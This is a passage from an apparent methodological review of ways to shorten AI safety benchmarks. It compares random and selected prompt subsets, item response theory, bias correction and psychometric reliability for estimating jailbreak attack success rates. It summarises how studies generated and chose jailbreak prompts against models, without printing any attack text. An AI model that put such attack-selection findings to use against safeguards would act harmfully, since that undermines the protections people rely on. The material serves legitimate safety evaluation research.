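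The regression is also a source of error, even when the items are random. In Zhang and colleagues' test, ridge regression on random items had an error of 13.6 points for stronger models, and quadrupling the number of items reduced it only to 11.1. The weights are fitted to weaker models, and the relation between subset results and full scores may be different for stronger ones. All models that pass every item in the subset get the same prediction, whatever their true scores. The penalty on large weights also pulls predictions toward the average of the calibration models. Bowyer and colleagues saw a mild form of this pull even among similar models, with predictions too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest.

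A random draw with a plain average avoids both problems because it does not use earlier models. tinyBenchmarks also performed better than the other selection methods, probably because its clusters cover the whole range of difficulty and its item curves extend beyond the abilities of the calibration models.

Scores were much easier to predict for models from an unfamiliar developer than for stronger models. When Bowyer and colleagues left one model family at a time out of the calibration set, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had an MAE of 1.50 points and a rank correlation of 0.912 on the omitted family, compared with 2.68 points and 0.847 for a random draw.

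### Correcting the random draw

The bias-corrected method uses regression only to adjust the result of a random draw. Its full name is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), and Zhang and colleagues introduced it to benchmark shortening. For each new model, the tester fits a regression that predicts the model's result on an item from the calibration models' results on the same item. The fit uses the items in the subset, and the tester then applies it to every item in the full set. If $\bar y_S$ is the new model's actual average on the subset, and $\bar g_S$ and $\bar g_N$ are its average predicted results on the subset and the full set, their formula simplifies to

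$$\hat s = \bar y_S + (\bar g_N - \bar g_S).$$

Suppose a model passes 60% of the subset, and the regression predicts 55% on the subset and 58% on the full set. The subset then appears to be 3 points harder than the full set, so the estimate for the full set is 63%. If an error lowered every prediction by 20 points, the 3-point gap would remain and the estimate would still be 63%.

The estimate therefore approaches the true score as the subset grows, even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions reduce the benefit. If predicted and actual results on individual items correlate at 0.5, the correction removes up to a quarter of the variance, which has about the same effect as adding 17 items to a 50-item test. Zhang and colleagues found that the correction reduced the error by 30% on average for similar models, but by only 13% for stronger ones. With 200 items, the reduction for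 stronger models was 2%. *BayesAME* (2026) describes a Bayesian extension that matched or beat the original on two of the benchmarks.

### Choosing items from their text

A new benchmark has no past results to learn from. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, choose items using only their text, including reference answers and other scoring information. The similarity $w_{ij}$ between two items is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, with negative values set to zero. The method, facility location, then looks for the subset $S$ that maximises

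$$\sum_{i} \max_{j \in S} w_{ij}.$$

The sum adds up each item's similarity to the nearest chosen item, across the full set. Choosing another item from a part of the benchmark that the subset already covers therefore adds little to the total. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Choosing the item that increases the total most at each step is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible total.

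A test of facility location used 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and results from 18 recent models. Errors are relative, so an estimate of 45% for a true score of 50% counts as a 10% error. With 80 prompts, facility location had an average error of 5.0% in the overall score, compared with 8.4% for a random draw. With 200 prompts, the errors were 5.3% and 7.9%. Errors for separate skills, such as coding or mathematics, were larger, at 11.3% and 17.4% with 200 prompts.

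Some of this advantage may come from stratification. Yao and colleagues' method treats prompts from different benchmarks as having no similarity, which spreads the subset over the 35 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 of the prompts, and MMLU has more. If the random baseline drew from the whole pool, 80 prompts would include more than 30 from these two on average, leaving fewer than 50 for the other 33 benchmarks. Facility location still beat random selection when prompts from different benchmarks could count as similar, but a random draw stratified by benchmark would have been a fairer comparison. Yao and colleagues' main measures compare scores, so they provide little evidence about rankings.

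Bean and colleagues' method, Scales++, also chooses items by content. GPT-4o rates how much each item demands of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5. They cluster the items by these ratings and predict the full score partly from how the model does at each level of demand. With 143 of the Open LLM Leaderboard's 28,659 items (0.5%), the mean absolute error was 2.9 points, which they report is 63% lower than with random selection.

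That comparison is hard to accept because it implies an MAE of about 7.8 points for 143 random items. By sampling theory, a simple random draw of that size should have an MAE of at most 3.3 points, whatever the model's true score. The discrepancy may arise because the two sides used different averages. The leaderboard weights its six tests equally, but 84% of its items come from MMLU and one other test, so a plain average over randomly drawn items would estimate a different quantity. A correctly weighted random draw might come close to Scales++ without any ratings.

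### Why the papers disagree

Papers often compare a new method that uses both selection and regression with a random draw that uses neither, so they credit selection with gains that come from regression. Papers can also blame selection for errors that come from how they estimate scores. Yao and colleagues found that choosing the hardest items gave errors of almost 70%, and choosing the items that correlated best with overall scores gave errors of around 40%. But they estimated scores with plain averages, and a subset of hard items will always give a low average. Bowyer and colleagues found that Anchor Points improved markedly when they replaced its weighted average with kernel ridge regression.

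The number of calibration models matters as well. Zhang and colleagues had at least 63 per benchmark in their test on similar models and at least 42 in their test on stronger ones, while Bowyer and colleagues used 15, 30 or 50. With very few models, mRMR could not reliably identify the informative items, and tinyBenchmarks gave lower errors. Yao and colleagues calibrated on only 12 models in each round. When they changed which 12 they used, the similarities between items estimated from past results changed a good deal, with correlations between rounds as low as 0.30 on one benchmark, while similarities based on text did not change.

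*Learning More from Less* (2026) handles a shortage of calibration models by reducing their results on each item to the share of models that got it right. It then fits a separate regression for each new model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses incomplete records in which earlier models may have answered different questions.

Selection methods tend to have less advantage over a random draw as the subset grows. The random draw becomes more accurate, which leaves little error to remove. The regression also has more weights to estimate from the same number of calibration models, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its advantage shrank as the number of items grew relative to the number of models. Results for 30 anchor points are therefore weak evidence for subsets as large as 10% of MMLU, which is about 1,400 questions.

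A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Bowyer and colleagues' tests with few calibration models, tinyBenchmarks gave low errors but ranked the models less well. Results from a single random subset are also a weak baseline because draws vary so much. Ling and colleagues designed BestRand to reduce this variation.

### Refusal data

None of these comparisons used a refusal benchmark. The methods accept yes-or-no outcomes, so a tester could apply them to a response matrix without changes, but most of the outcomes may be refusals.

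If 1% of models fail an item, there is a 74% chance that none of 30 calibration models will fail it. The item's column is then constant and useless for selection and regression, even though a new model might fail the item. mRMR discards far more items than these. To estimate an item's relevance, Bowyer and colleagues compare each model with the five nearest models that had the same outcome, and set the relevance to zero if there are too few. An item can therefore count as relevant only if at least six of the 30 models fail it. In a refusal test, this would rule out every prompt that fewer than 20% of the calibration models fail, including many that might separate the safest models. A tester could compare fewer neighbours, but the estimates would be noisier.

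The bias correction is also limited for very safe models. If a model refuses every prompt in the subset, the regression has only refusals to fit and predicts refusal for every prompt, so the correction is zero and the estimated ASR stays at 0%. With only two or three unsafe responses, the regression has little more information to fit.

Low ASRs can also make a poor method look good. If five models have true ASRs of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, a formula that predicts 3% for all of them has an MAE of 1.2 points. This is lower than any error in the tables above, but identical predictions cannot rank the models. A tester should therefore compare any method with this constant guess as well as with a random draw, and check its rankings separately.

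Choosing prompts by topic is unlikely to help much with jailbreaks. In the MLCommons results, the type of harm explained only 0.4% of the variance in outcomes under attack, so a subset that covers all the topics evenly could still be too easy or too hard. An embedding might also pick up the attack style, which explains somewhat more of the variance, but none of these studies tested this.

The failure with stronger models matters most for a safety ranking, because a new model may well be safer than all the calibration models. If it refuses every prompt in a subset chosen to separate older models, the regression will probably overstate its ASR and give the same estimate to every other model that refuses them all. A tester who expects such models has good reason to draw at least some of the prompts at random from the full set.

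## What happened when safety benchmarks themselves were shortened?

Two studies published in 2026 shortened safety benchmarks and checked the results on held-out models. In both, a few dozen prompts were usually enough to rank a varied group of models roughly correctly. Choosing the prompts carefully helped most in very short tests. Randomly chosen prompts did about as well once there were enough of them, which took fewer than 20 on one benchmark and several hundred on another. Both studies used mostly plain requests, and the little evidence on jailbreak versions comes from research with other aims.

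### Six benchmarks and up to 82 models

Spagliardi and colleagues took existing results for four benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They ran 29 models themselves on two multiple-choice benchmarks, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, the second of which covers knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Collecting about 370,000 answers took a day and cost about $100, so shortening such benchmarks saves little money.

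The table shows average rho on ten held-out models. For most benchmarks, the two sizes are the smallest at which the adaptive test reached 0.90 and the largest at which it still beat a random draw. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test never reached 0.90, and the team stopped at just over 3,000 questions. Marginal Fisher is the static method that adds whichever item most reduces the models' standard errors. "Most disagreement" is a simpler static method, adapted from one called DISCO.

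| Benchmark | Full set | Subset | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher | Most disagreement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| | | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | | 260 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
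| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| | | 63 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | | 234 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| | | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The most striking result was on AIR-Bench, where six adaptively selected prompts replaced 5,694, a 99.9% reduction. Six random prompts did much worse, partly because they allow only seven different attack success rates, so some of the ten models must tie. But 38 random prompts had a rho of 0.93 and were still a 99.3% reduction. Adaptive selection therefore saved at most 32 prompts per model compared with random selection.

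That saving is worthwhile only if the calibration data already exist. Running 72 calibration models on the full benchmark takes about 410,000 responses. With 32 prompts saved per new model, a tester who had to collect those responses would need to test at least 12,800 new models to make up for them. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory for benchmarks that testers will reuse many times, and the full set for one-off tests.

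The study's conference abstract gives smaller reductions in prompts on AIR-Bench than the longer version does, 99.7% for the adaptive test and 99.0% for the static one. That leaves about 17 and 57 prompts, compared with six and about 11 in the longer version. If the static test needs 57 prompts, it has no advantage over a random draw on this benchmark.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that larger random draws catch up because they happen to include AIR-Bench's few highly discriminating prompts. That seems unlikely, because a random draw of 50 would include less than 1% of those prompts on average. More likely, ordinary prompts are good enough to rank such a varied group of models.

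Selection made a bigger difference on Anthropic's red-team prompts. Most models there had ASRs below 5%, so 51 random prompts would draw fewer than three unsafe responses from a typical model, and many models would tie. But choosing the 51 prompts with the highest total information did worse than drawing 51 at random, with a rho of 0.68 compared with 0.78.

### Where random choice won

On HarmBench, 17 randomly chosen prompts ranked the models slightly better than 17 chosen adaptively, but the difference of 0.02 is too small to favour either method. This result therefore gives a tester no reason to do the calibration that adaptive selection requires.

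On SafetyBench, the adaptive test beat random draws with 19 questions, at about 0.71 to 0.46, but did far worse on the longest tests. Random draws reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with over 3,000.

The problem must be the choice of questions rather than the scoring method, because ability estimates from random questions also had a rho of 0.97. Holding out ten of the 29 models left only 19 for calibration, so many of the 11,435 questions probably looked informative by chance. Spreading the questions over the range of difficulty seems to have reduced the problem. A version of Marginal Fisher that takes questions in turn from different difficulty bands had a higher rho, 0.84 at 68 questions and 0.91 at over 3,000.

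Ability estimates added little on any of the six benchmarks when the prompts were chosen at random. They raised rho from 0.73 to 0.74 with six prompts on AIR-Bench and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.80 with 78 prompts on WMDP-Bio. They helped much more in Hofmann and colleagues' pretraining tests, where the aim was to predict ranks on a different benchmark. Here the target is the raw score on the full set, which the raw score on a random subset already estimates directly.

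### A simpler way to choose prompts

The disagreement method needs no item response model. Let $p_j$ be the share of calibration models that respond safely to prompt $j$. The method keeps the prompts with the highest entropy,

$$H_j = -p_j\log p_j - (1-p_j)\log(1-p_j),$$

which is greatest when half of the models respond safely and half do not. A tester could do this with a spreadsheet. With 51 of Anthropic's prompts, it matched the adaptive test at 0.91, and with 20 prompts from SimpleSafetyTests it was marginally ahead, at 0.92 to 0.91.

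It was weaker on AIR-Bench with six prompts and on WMDP-Bio with 78. No static method did best on every benchmark. A version of Anchor Points had the highest rho on HarmBench, 0.94 with 17 prompts, but only 0.77 with 51 of Anthropic's prompts, slightly worse than choosing prompts at random. A tester who tries several methods and reports the best one will therefore overstate how well it works, unless they confirm the result on another group of models.

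### Predicting the savings from the spread of discrimination

Spagliardi and colleagues propose dividing the standard deviation of discrimination by its mean to judge quickly whether adaptive selection is worthwhile. The higher the ratio, the more an adaptive test should save.

The next table compares this ratio with the adaptive test's lead over a random draw. Each lead comes from the smallest test on which the adaptive method reached 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it comes from the longest test.

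| Benchmark | Spread of discrimination | Prompts | Adaptive rho minus random rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 0.97 | 78 | +0.04 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | over 3,000 | −0.15 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 6 | +0.18 |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 0.69 | 51 | +0.13 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | 17 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | 20 | +0.16 |

The rank correlation between the ratio and the lead is −0.31. If we instead use the 19-question result for SafetyBench, where the adaptive test led by 0.25, the correlation becomes +0.20. Six benchmarks tested at different lengths cannot show that the ratio is useless, but they give little reason to rely on it. Spagliardi and colleagues call it a rule of thumb and acknowledge that HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests don't fit it.

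The ratio ignores prompt difficulty. Nearly every model refuses most of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, so most prompts in a random draw do little to separate the models, even though the prompts have similar discriminations. An adaptive test can pick the harder ones. Estimation error also inflates the ratio, probably most for SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, which had only 29 models.

### Eight benchmarks and up to 192 models

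Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected their own responses, one from each model to each prompt, and scored them with each benchmark's judge. They repeated the procedure for 20 random splits of the models, calibrating on 75% and testing on the rest.

Their random baseline was fairer than most. For each test length, they drew 100 random sets with the same number of prompts from each benchmark as the selected test, and used the same spline to convert results into full scores. Any advantage for the selected test therefore comes from the choice of prompts.

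They built three static tests of 25 items each, one for each broad ability they found in the data. Refusal strictness, which HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure, is the ability most relevant to jailbreaks. The last column gives the estimated number of random prompts needed to match the error of the 25 selected ones, assuming error falls with the square root of test length.

| Ability | RMSE, selected | RMSE, random | Rho, selected | Rho, random | Equivalent random prompts |
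|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 34 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 27 |

For refusal strictness, 25 random prompts already reached 0.90, and selection was worth about 19 more. For contextual harm, it was worth about two.

A post by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. This can't be right, because errors that small would leave the models in almost exactly the right order, with a rho well above 0.94. An RMSE of 0.047 more likely means 4.7 percentage points on a score from 0 to 1.

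The adaptive tests were even shorter, at about ten prompts. They estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts, and rho was between 0.92 and 0.94. (OR-Bench-Hard tests for unnecessary refusals, using harmless requests that look harmful.) By the same square-root rule, ten adaptive prompts were as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones.

The advantage of adaptive prompts shrank quickly as the tests got longer. With 25 prompts, they reduced error by 4 to 21%. With 50, random prompts estimated the score at least as well as adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. The 50-prompt adaptive tests still ranked models well, with a rho of at least 0.90 on seven benchmarks.

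Selection beat random draws up to larger test sizes when the target was a combined score on all eight benchmarks. A random draw needed about 55 prompts to match the error of 25 adaptive ones, and between 75 and 100 to match their rho of 0.92. Twenty-five random prompts include only about three from each benchmark, so choosing them well helps more. But the combined score also covers truthfulness and unnecessary refusals, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many prompts a test of refusal robustness alone needs.

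### Why the studies seem to disagree about HarmBench

The efficiency results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues broadly agree with those of Spagliardi and colleagues, as the former write in their post. On HarmBench, however, only one of the two teams found an advantage for adaptive selection, and their tests differed in several ways.

| | Spagliardi and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
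| Prompts | 400 | 296 after cleaning |
| Responses | from HELM Safety | collected by the team |
| Scoring by a language model | only the highest safety grade counts as safe | HarmBench's own judge |
| Calibration models | at most 72 | up to 144 |
| Held-out models per split | 10 | up to 48 |
| Main measure | rho | RMSE of the predicted score |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues emphasise score error, while Spagliardi and colleagues report only rankings. A useful gain in estimating scores can look like a small gain in ranking. In the refusal-strictness test, for example, selection reduced score error by 24% but raised rho only from 0.90 to 0.94.

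The number of held-out models also affects rho. If true and estimated scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of $c$, the average rho among $M$ models is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{6}{\pi(M+1)}\left[\arcsin c + (M-2)\arcsin\frac{c}{2}\right].$$

With $c = 0.945$, this gives a rho of 0.93 for 48 models but 0.90 for ten, so the same test gets a lower rho when it ranks fewer models. Spagliardi and colleagues' adaptive result of 0.90 and the other team's range of 0.92 to 0.94 could therefore reflect almost the same accuracy, although one used 17 prompts and the other about ten.

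Some real difference may remain. A larger calibration group gives better estimates of discrimination, which helps an adaptive test but not a random draw. The scoring rules may also matter, because counting only the highest grade as safe turns borderline responses into failures, which changes which prompts separate the models. A tester would have to vary one factor at a time on the same response matrix to find out how much each contributes. Neither study suggests that adaptive selection helps much on HarmBench once a test has 50 prompts.

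### Varied groups are easy to rank

Both teams tested their short versions on very mixed groups of models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 models, ranging from a billion parameters to about a trillion. These include models that hobbyists adapted for role-play and even Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to classify unsafe content.

A simple calculation shows how much this variety helps. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the models' true ASRs, $v$ the variance of one outcome and $r$ the correlation between models. With $k$ random prompts, the correlation between true and estimated ASRs is about

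$$c = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + v(1-r)/k}}.$$

If $S$ is 20 percentage points, $v$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.3, the two formulas together predict that groups of ten models will have an average rho of 0.73 with six random prompts and 0.91 with 38. The AIR-Bench results were 0.73 and 0.93. These inputs are only round numbers, but they show that ordinary sampling can produce similar results without any special prompts.

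If the models' ASRs instead had a standard deviation of 5 points, 38 random prompts would give an average rho of only 0.57. Restoring it to 0.91 would take about 550 of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts. A developer comparing several versions of one model, or a buyer choosing among the safest products, is more likely to face this narrower spread.

Neither study reports how often a short test put two close models in the right order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came closest by checking whether 40-item tests could tell models apart. Of 8,911 pairs, 99.5% differed clearly on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The tests could not separate the other 41 pairs, 24 of which were snapshots or size variants from the same company.

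The 99.5% is weak evidence about ranking by refusal, because each pair had eight chances to differ, including on truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. Even if each test separated only half of the pairs, independently of the others, 99.6% of pairs would differ on at least one test. Models with similar abilities also differed considerably, with the 41 inseparable pairs having different outcomes on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the full set.

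Random splits can also divide closely related models, such as GPT-4o mini and a dated snapshot of it, between the calibration and test groups.

### What an average over splits can hide

A tester normally builds one short test and keeps using it, so the worst cases matter as well as the average. An average rho of 0.91 could mean that nearly every short test has a rho close to 0.91, or that nine in ten have a rho of 0.94 and the tenth has 0.64.

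Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the average over 20 splits. If the splits were independent, the range covering 95% of the results from individual splits would be about four and a half times as wide.

On general benchmarks, Ling and colleagues' BestRand procedure reduced the average error by 16.4% and the risk of a large error by 50.2% compared with competing methods. Two methods with similar average errors can therefore differ considerably in how often they produce large ones. Unrepresentative samples of prompts may affect rankings less than scores, which could be checked by reporting the worst 5% of rank correlations alongside the average.

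### Evidence from jailbreak prompts

The two shortening studies mostly use plain requests. The main exception, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection, tests whether models still respond safely when the style of a request changes. Even this benchmark does not apply a range of jailbreaks to the same seed requests.

Some evidence suggests that plain requests and attacks rank models similarly. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed safety tests with a benchmark that generates new adversarial prompts. Every fixed test of refusal correlated positively with that benchmark, including Anthropic's red-team prompts and SimpleSafetyTests. But many pairs of models can still swap order when the correlation is positive, as GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct did when SORRY-Bench's requests were reworded.

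In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) came closest to shortening a set of jailbreaks. They started with 2,622 prompts, nearly all of them the last messages of adversarial conversations, and sent each as a single request. They then tried to predict 79 models' attack success rates on the whole set using between 1 and 100 randomly chosen prompts. They split the models at random 200 times, each time using 50 to build the predictor and 29 to test it.

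Their method uses what a model writes as well as whether it complies. They turn each response into an embedding and place models with similar responses close together on a map. They predict a new model's ASR from its position on the map, using data from models already tested on the full benchmark. They combine this prediction with the model's ASR on the short test and, in one version, with an estimate from a one-parameter item response model.

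With five prompts, the version that combined all three had a mean absolute error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for item response theory alone. For a model with a true ASR of 30%, estimating ASR from the share of unsafe responses to five random prompts would be off by about 17 points on average. Even an error of 10.8 points is too large to rank most models. Combining the map and the count took up to five prompts, depending on the judge, to beat a guess based on the average ASR of the same company's other models.

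With 50 prompts, Helm and colleagues could identify the quarter of models with the highest ASRs quite well, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong in the top quarter, and recall is the share of the top quarter that the method flags. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.25. The map alone scored 0.87, and adding the count of unsafe responses raised this to 0.94.

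The count's weight in the combined prediction rose from 17% with one prompt to 84% with 50, and with larger samples the count alone performed about as well as the combination. Similarly, past results on the plain benchmarks mattered most in very short tests. But the team did not report rank correlations, and one of its 12 prompt categories was harmless requests, for which complying is not a safety failure. So the results support using 50 random prompts to find the most vulnerable models in a mixed group, but they don't show how well those prompts would rank the rest.

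In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) selected jailbreak prompts mainly to find ones that work on many models. They applied published attacks to 200 HarmBench requests using four small models, then chose 500 of the prompts this produced. They also measured how well each selection separated ten new models by counting the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals for attack success rate did not overlap.

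| Choice of 500 single-message prompts | Average ASR | Pairs separated, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 |
| Most successful prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 |
| Mixture of the two selection rules | 80.3% | 34 |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 32 |

Randomly chosen prompts separated the most pairs of models. A prompt that defeats nearly every model does little to rank them, so choosing the most successful attacks is a poor way to build a ranking test, even if it is useful for finding weaknesses. The pattern was less clear for attacks spread over several messages, where random choice separated 31 pairs and the mixture separated 36.

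Even with 500 random jailbreak prompts, six pairs of models remained unresolved because their confidence intervals overlapped. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict standard, and it ignores the precision gained by giving both models the same prompts. However, the 500 prompts included several versions of many requests, and the intervals were too narrow if they treated those versions as unrelated.

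Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues also checked whether different selections gave the same ranking, using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Increasing the test from 500 of the most successful prompts to 1,000 gave a tau of 0.956, meaning one of the 45 model pairs changed order. A new selection that shared no prompts with the original 500 gave 0.822, or four changed pairs. Depending on which models moved, that corresponds to a rho between 0.88 and 0.95.

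The comparison with 1,000 prompts probably makes the test look more stable than it is, since both selections favour the same highly successful prompts. The comparison without shared prompts is stricter, but the new selection had to use less successful prompts, so the two selections differed in difficulty as well as by chance. Neither comparison shows how the ranking would change with 200 or 50 prompts. To measure that, a tester would need to run many models on a full set of jailbreak versions and draw smaller tests from it, keeping track of which prompts come from the same seed.

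## Does a short test still measure what the long one measured?

A subset can rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark and still leave out something the benchmark covered. Psychologists know this problem well because they often shorten questionnaires and exams to save time. They distinguish a test's reliability (how consistent its scores are) from its validity (whether the scores measure what the tester wants to know). Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the sins of short-form development*, criticised developers for being too optimistic that a short form would keep the validity of the long one. They wanted strong evidence for each short form, but did not oppose short forms in general, as some earlier reviewers had.

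### How reliability falls with length

A benchmark's reliability is the correlation between models' scores on it and the scores they would get on a second benchmark with different prompts but the same length and mix. It is also the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from chance or the choice of prompts.

Spearman and Brown published a formula in 1910 that predicts how reliability changes with length. If a test of $N$ items has reliability $R_N$ and the tester keeps $k$ of them, then

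$$R_k = \frac{f R_N}{1-(1-f)R_N}, \qquad f = \frac{k}{N}.$$

For a 400-item test with a reliability of 0.98, keeping 100 items gives 0.245/0.265, or 0.92.

| Items kept | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The formula holds if the items are interchangeable, meaning that they all reflect the same ability equally well and have equally large, unrelated errors. Jailbreak prompts aren't interchangeable, since several may come from one seed and some distinguish between models much better than others. But Sijtsma (2012), in *Future of Psychometrics*, notes that the interchangeable parts can be blocks of items. A tester could build blocks of eleven prompts, one for each attack and each from a different seed, and apply the formula to the number of blocks.

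A carefully chosen subset of items may be more reliable than the formula predicts. *On the shortcomings of shortened tests* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2013) reviewed shortened tests from six psychology journals. Among 137 subtests that had lost roughly 40 to 60% of their items, average reliability fell from 0.84 to 0.77, while the formula predicts a drop to between 0.68 and 0.76. The test developers may have kept the better items, or they may have kept items that looked good by chance in their data.

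### Why high reliability is not enough for a decision

A short test can be reliable across a group and still measure individual members imprecisely. In *Shortening the S-STAI* (2013), Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma compared shortened versions of a 20-item anxiety questionnaire and found that shortening had a small effect on reliability but a large effect on the precision of individual scores. They considered the short versions acceptable for research, which mostly compares group averages, but potentially problematic for diagnosing a patient. Ranking models is closer to diagnosis, because each model's place matters.

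Sijtsma gives an example in which items are scored from 0 to 4, a person scores at the midpoint of the scale, and the cut-off for a decision is 60% of the maximum score. The 90% interval around the person's score excludes the cut-off with 20 items but includes it with eight, even though the eight-item test still has a reliability of 0.78, which many researchers would accept for so short a test.

A simulation of hiring decisions is closer to the task of picking the safest models. Simulated applicants took five subtests of equal length, and the employer selected the 10% with the highest total scores. The last column counts an applicant only if the employer would select them in at least nine out of ten repeats of the test.

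| Items per subtest | Reliability | Share of the true top 10% selected | Share of the true top 10% selected consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 72% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 81% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 87% | 58% |
| 40 | 0.96 | 91% | 70% |

Rejections were much more stable, and even with five items, 88% of the applicants outside the true top 10% would be rejected consistently. A short refusal test should likewise be better at keeping unsafe models off a shortlist than at deciding which safe models belong on it. The simulated items had difficulties near the cut-off and five possible scores each, so the same number of yes-or-no prompts would probably do worse.

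### Comparing a subset with a set that contains it

Studies of shortened benchmarks usually score the subset using responses from the full run. If a model happens to comply with one of the 50 chosen prompts, that response raises its ASR on both the subset and the full set. The two scores therefore correlate partly because they share responses. Psychologists call this the part-whole problem, and Levy published a correction for it in 1967. Some later researchers misapplied his formula and corrected too much.

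If the items are interchangeable, the correlation between a subset and the full set that contains it is

$$r_{\text{overlap}} = \sqrt{\frac{R_k}{R_N}},$$

while its correlation with a separate but equivalent set of $N$ items is

$$r_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{R_k R_N}.$$

The difference depends on how varied the models are, because the same test is less reliable for a group of similar models. The first row of the table uses the 400-item example above. The other rows have the same noise but a smaller spread in the models' true ASRs.

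| Spread of true ASRs | Reliability, 400 items | Reliability, 50 items | Correlation with the set containing them | Correlation with a separate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Overlap between the subset and the full benchmark matters little unless the models are similar or the subset is a large part of the benchmark. If every response were a coin flip, so that the benchmark measured nothing, a subset of $k$ prompts would still correlate with the full set of $N$ at $\sqrt{k/N}$. That correlation is 0.08 for 38 of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts, but 0.79 for 63 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, a size that Spagliardi and colleagues tested.

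*Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults* (2026) shows how large the effect can be with real data. The questionnaire's nine-item and six-item short forms correlated very strongly with the full 18-item version, but only at 0.70 and 0.60, respectively, with the items left out. These lower figures are cautious estimates, because the nine or twelve remaining items are also a short and noisy test.

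Overlap is fine if the tester only wants to estimate the ASR on that benchmark, because the chosen prompts are part of the set being measured. But it makes the correlation misleading as evidence about harmful requests in general.

### What an independent check needs

A jailbreak subset should be compared with prompts built from different seeds, because the prompts left over after choosing the subset may include other versions of the same seeds.

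The responses should be new as well. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* argues that psychologists can often skip a separate run of the short form, because fatigue and the order of items distort long tests more than short ones. That argument is stronger for language models, since a tester can send each prompt in a fresh conversation. But responses vary randomly from run to run. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated the refusal benchmark Do-Not-Answer, a typical model's outcome changed on 2.8% of the prompts.

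Judge errors are harder to remove. If a judge tends to misclassify one model's long refusals as compliance, that model's ASR will be too high on both the subset and any other prompts the same judge scores. The two scores will agree even though both are wrong. Detecting the error requires a different judge, preferably people reading at least a sample of the responses.

Even a short test that measures exactly the right thing will not correlate perfectly with independent prompts, because both scores contain noise. Spearman's correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the two reliabilities allow:

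$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_k R_h}},$$

where $R_h$ is the reliability of the independent set. With reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.98, the highest expected correlation is 0.92. If the tester observes 0.92, the short test is noisy but appears to measure the same thing as the independent set. An observed correlation of 0.80 gives a corrected value of 0.87, which suggests that the two tests partly measure different things.

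The tester can estimate each reliability from a response matrix with coefficient alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{s^2}\right),$$

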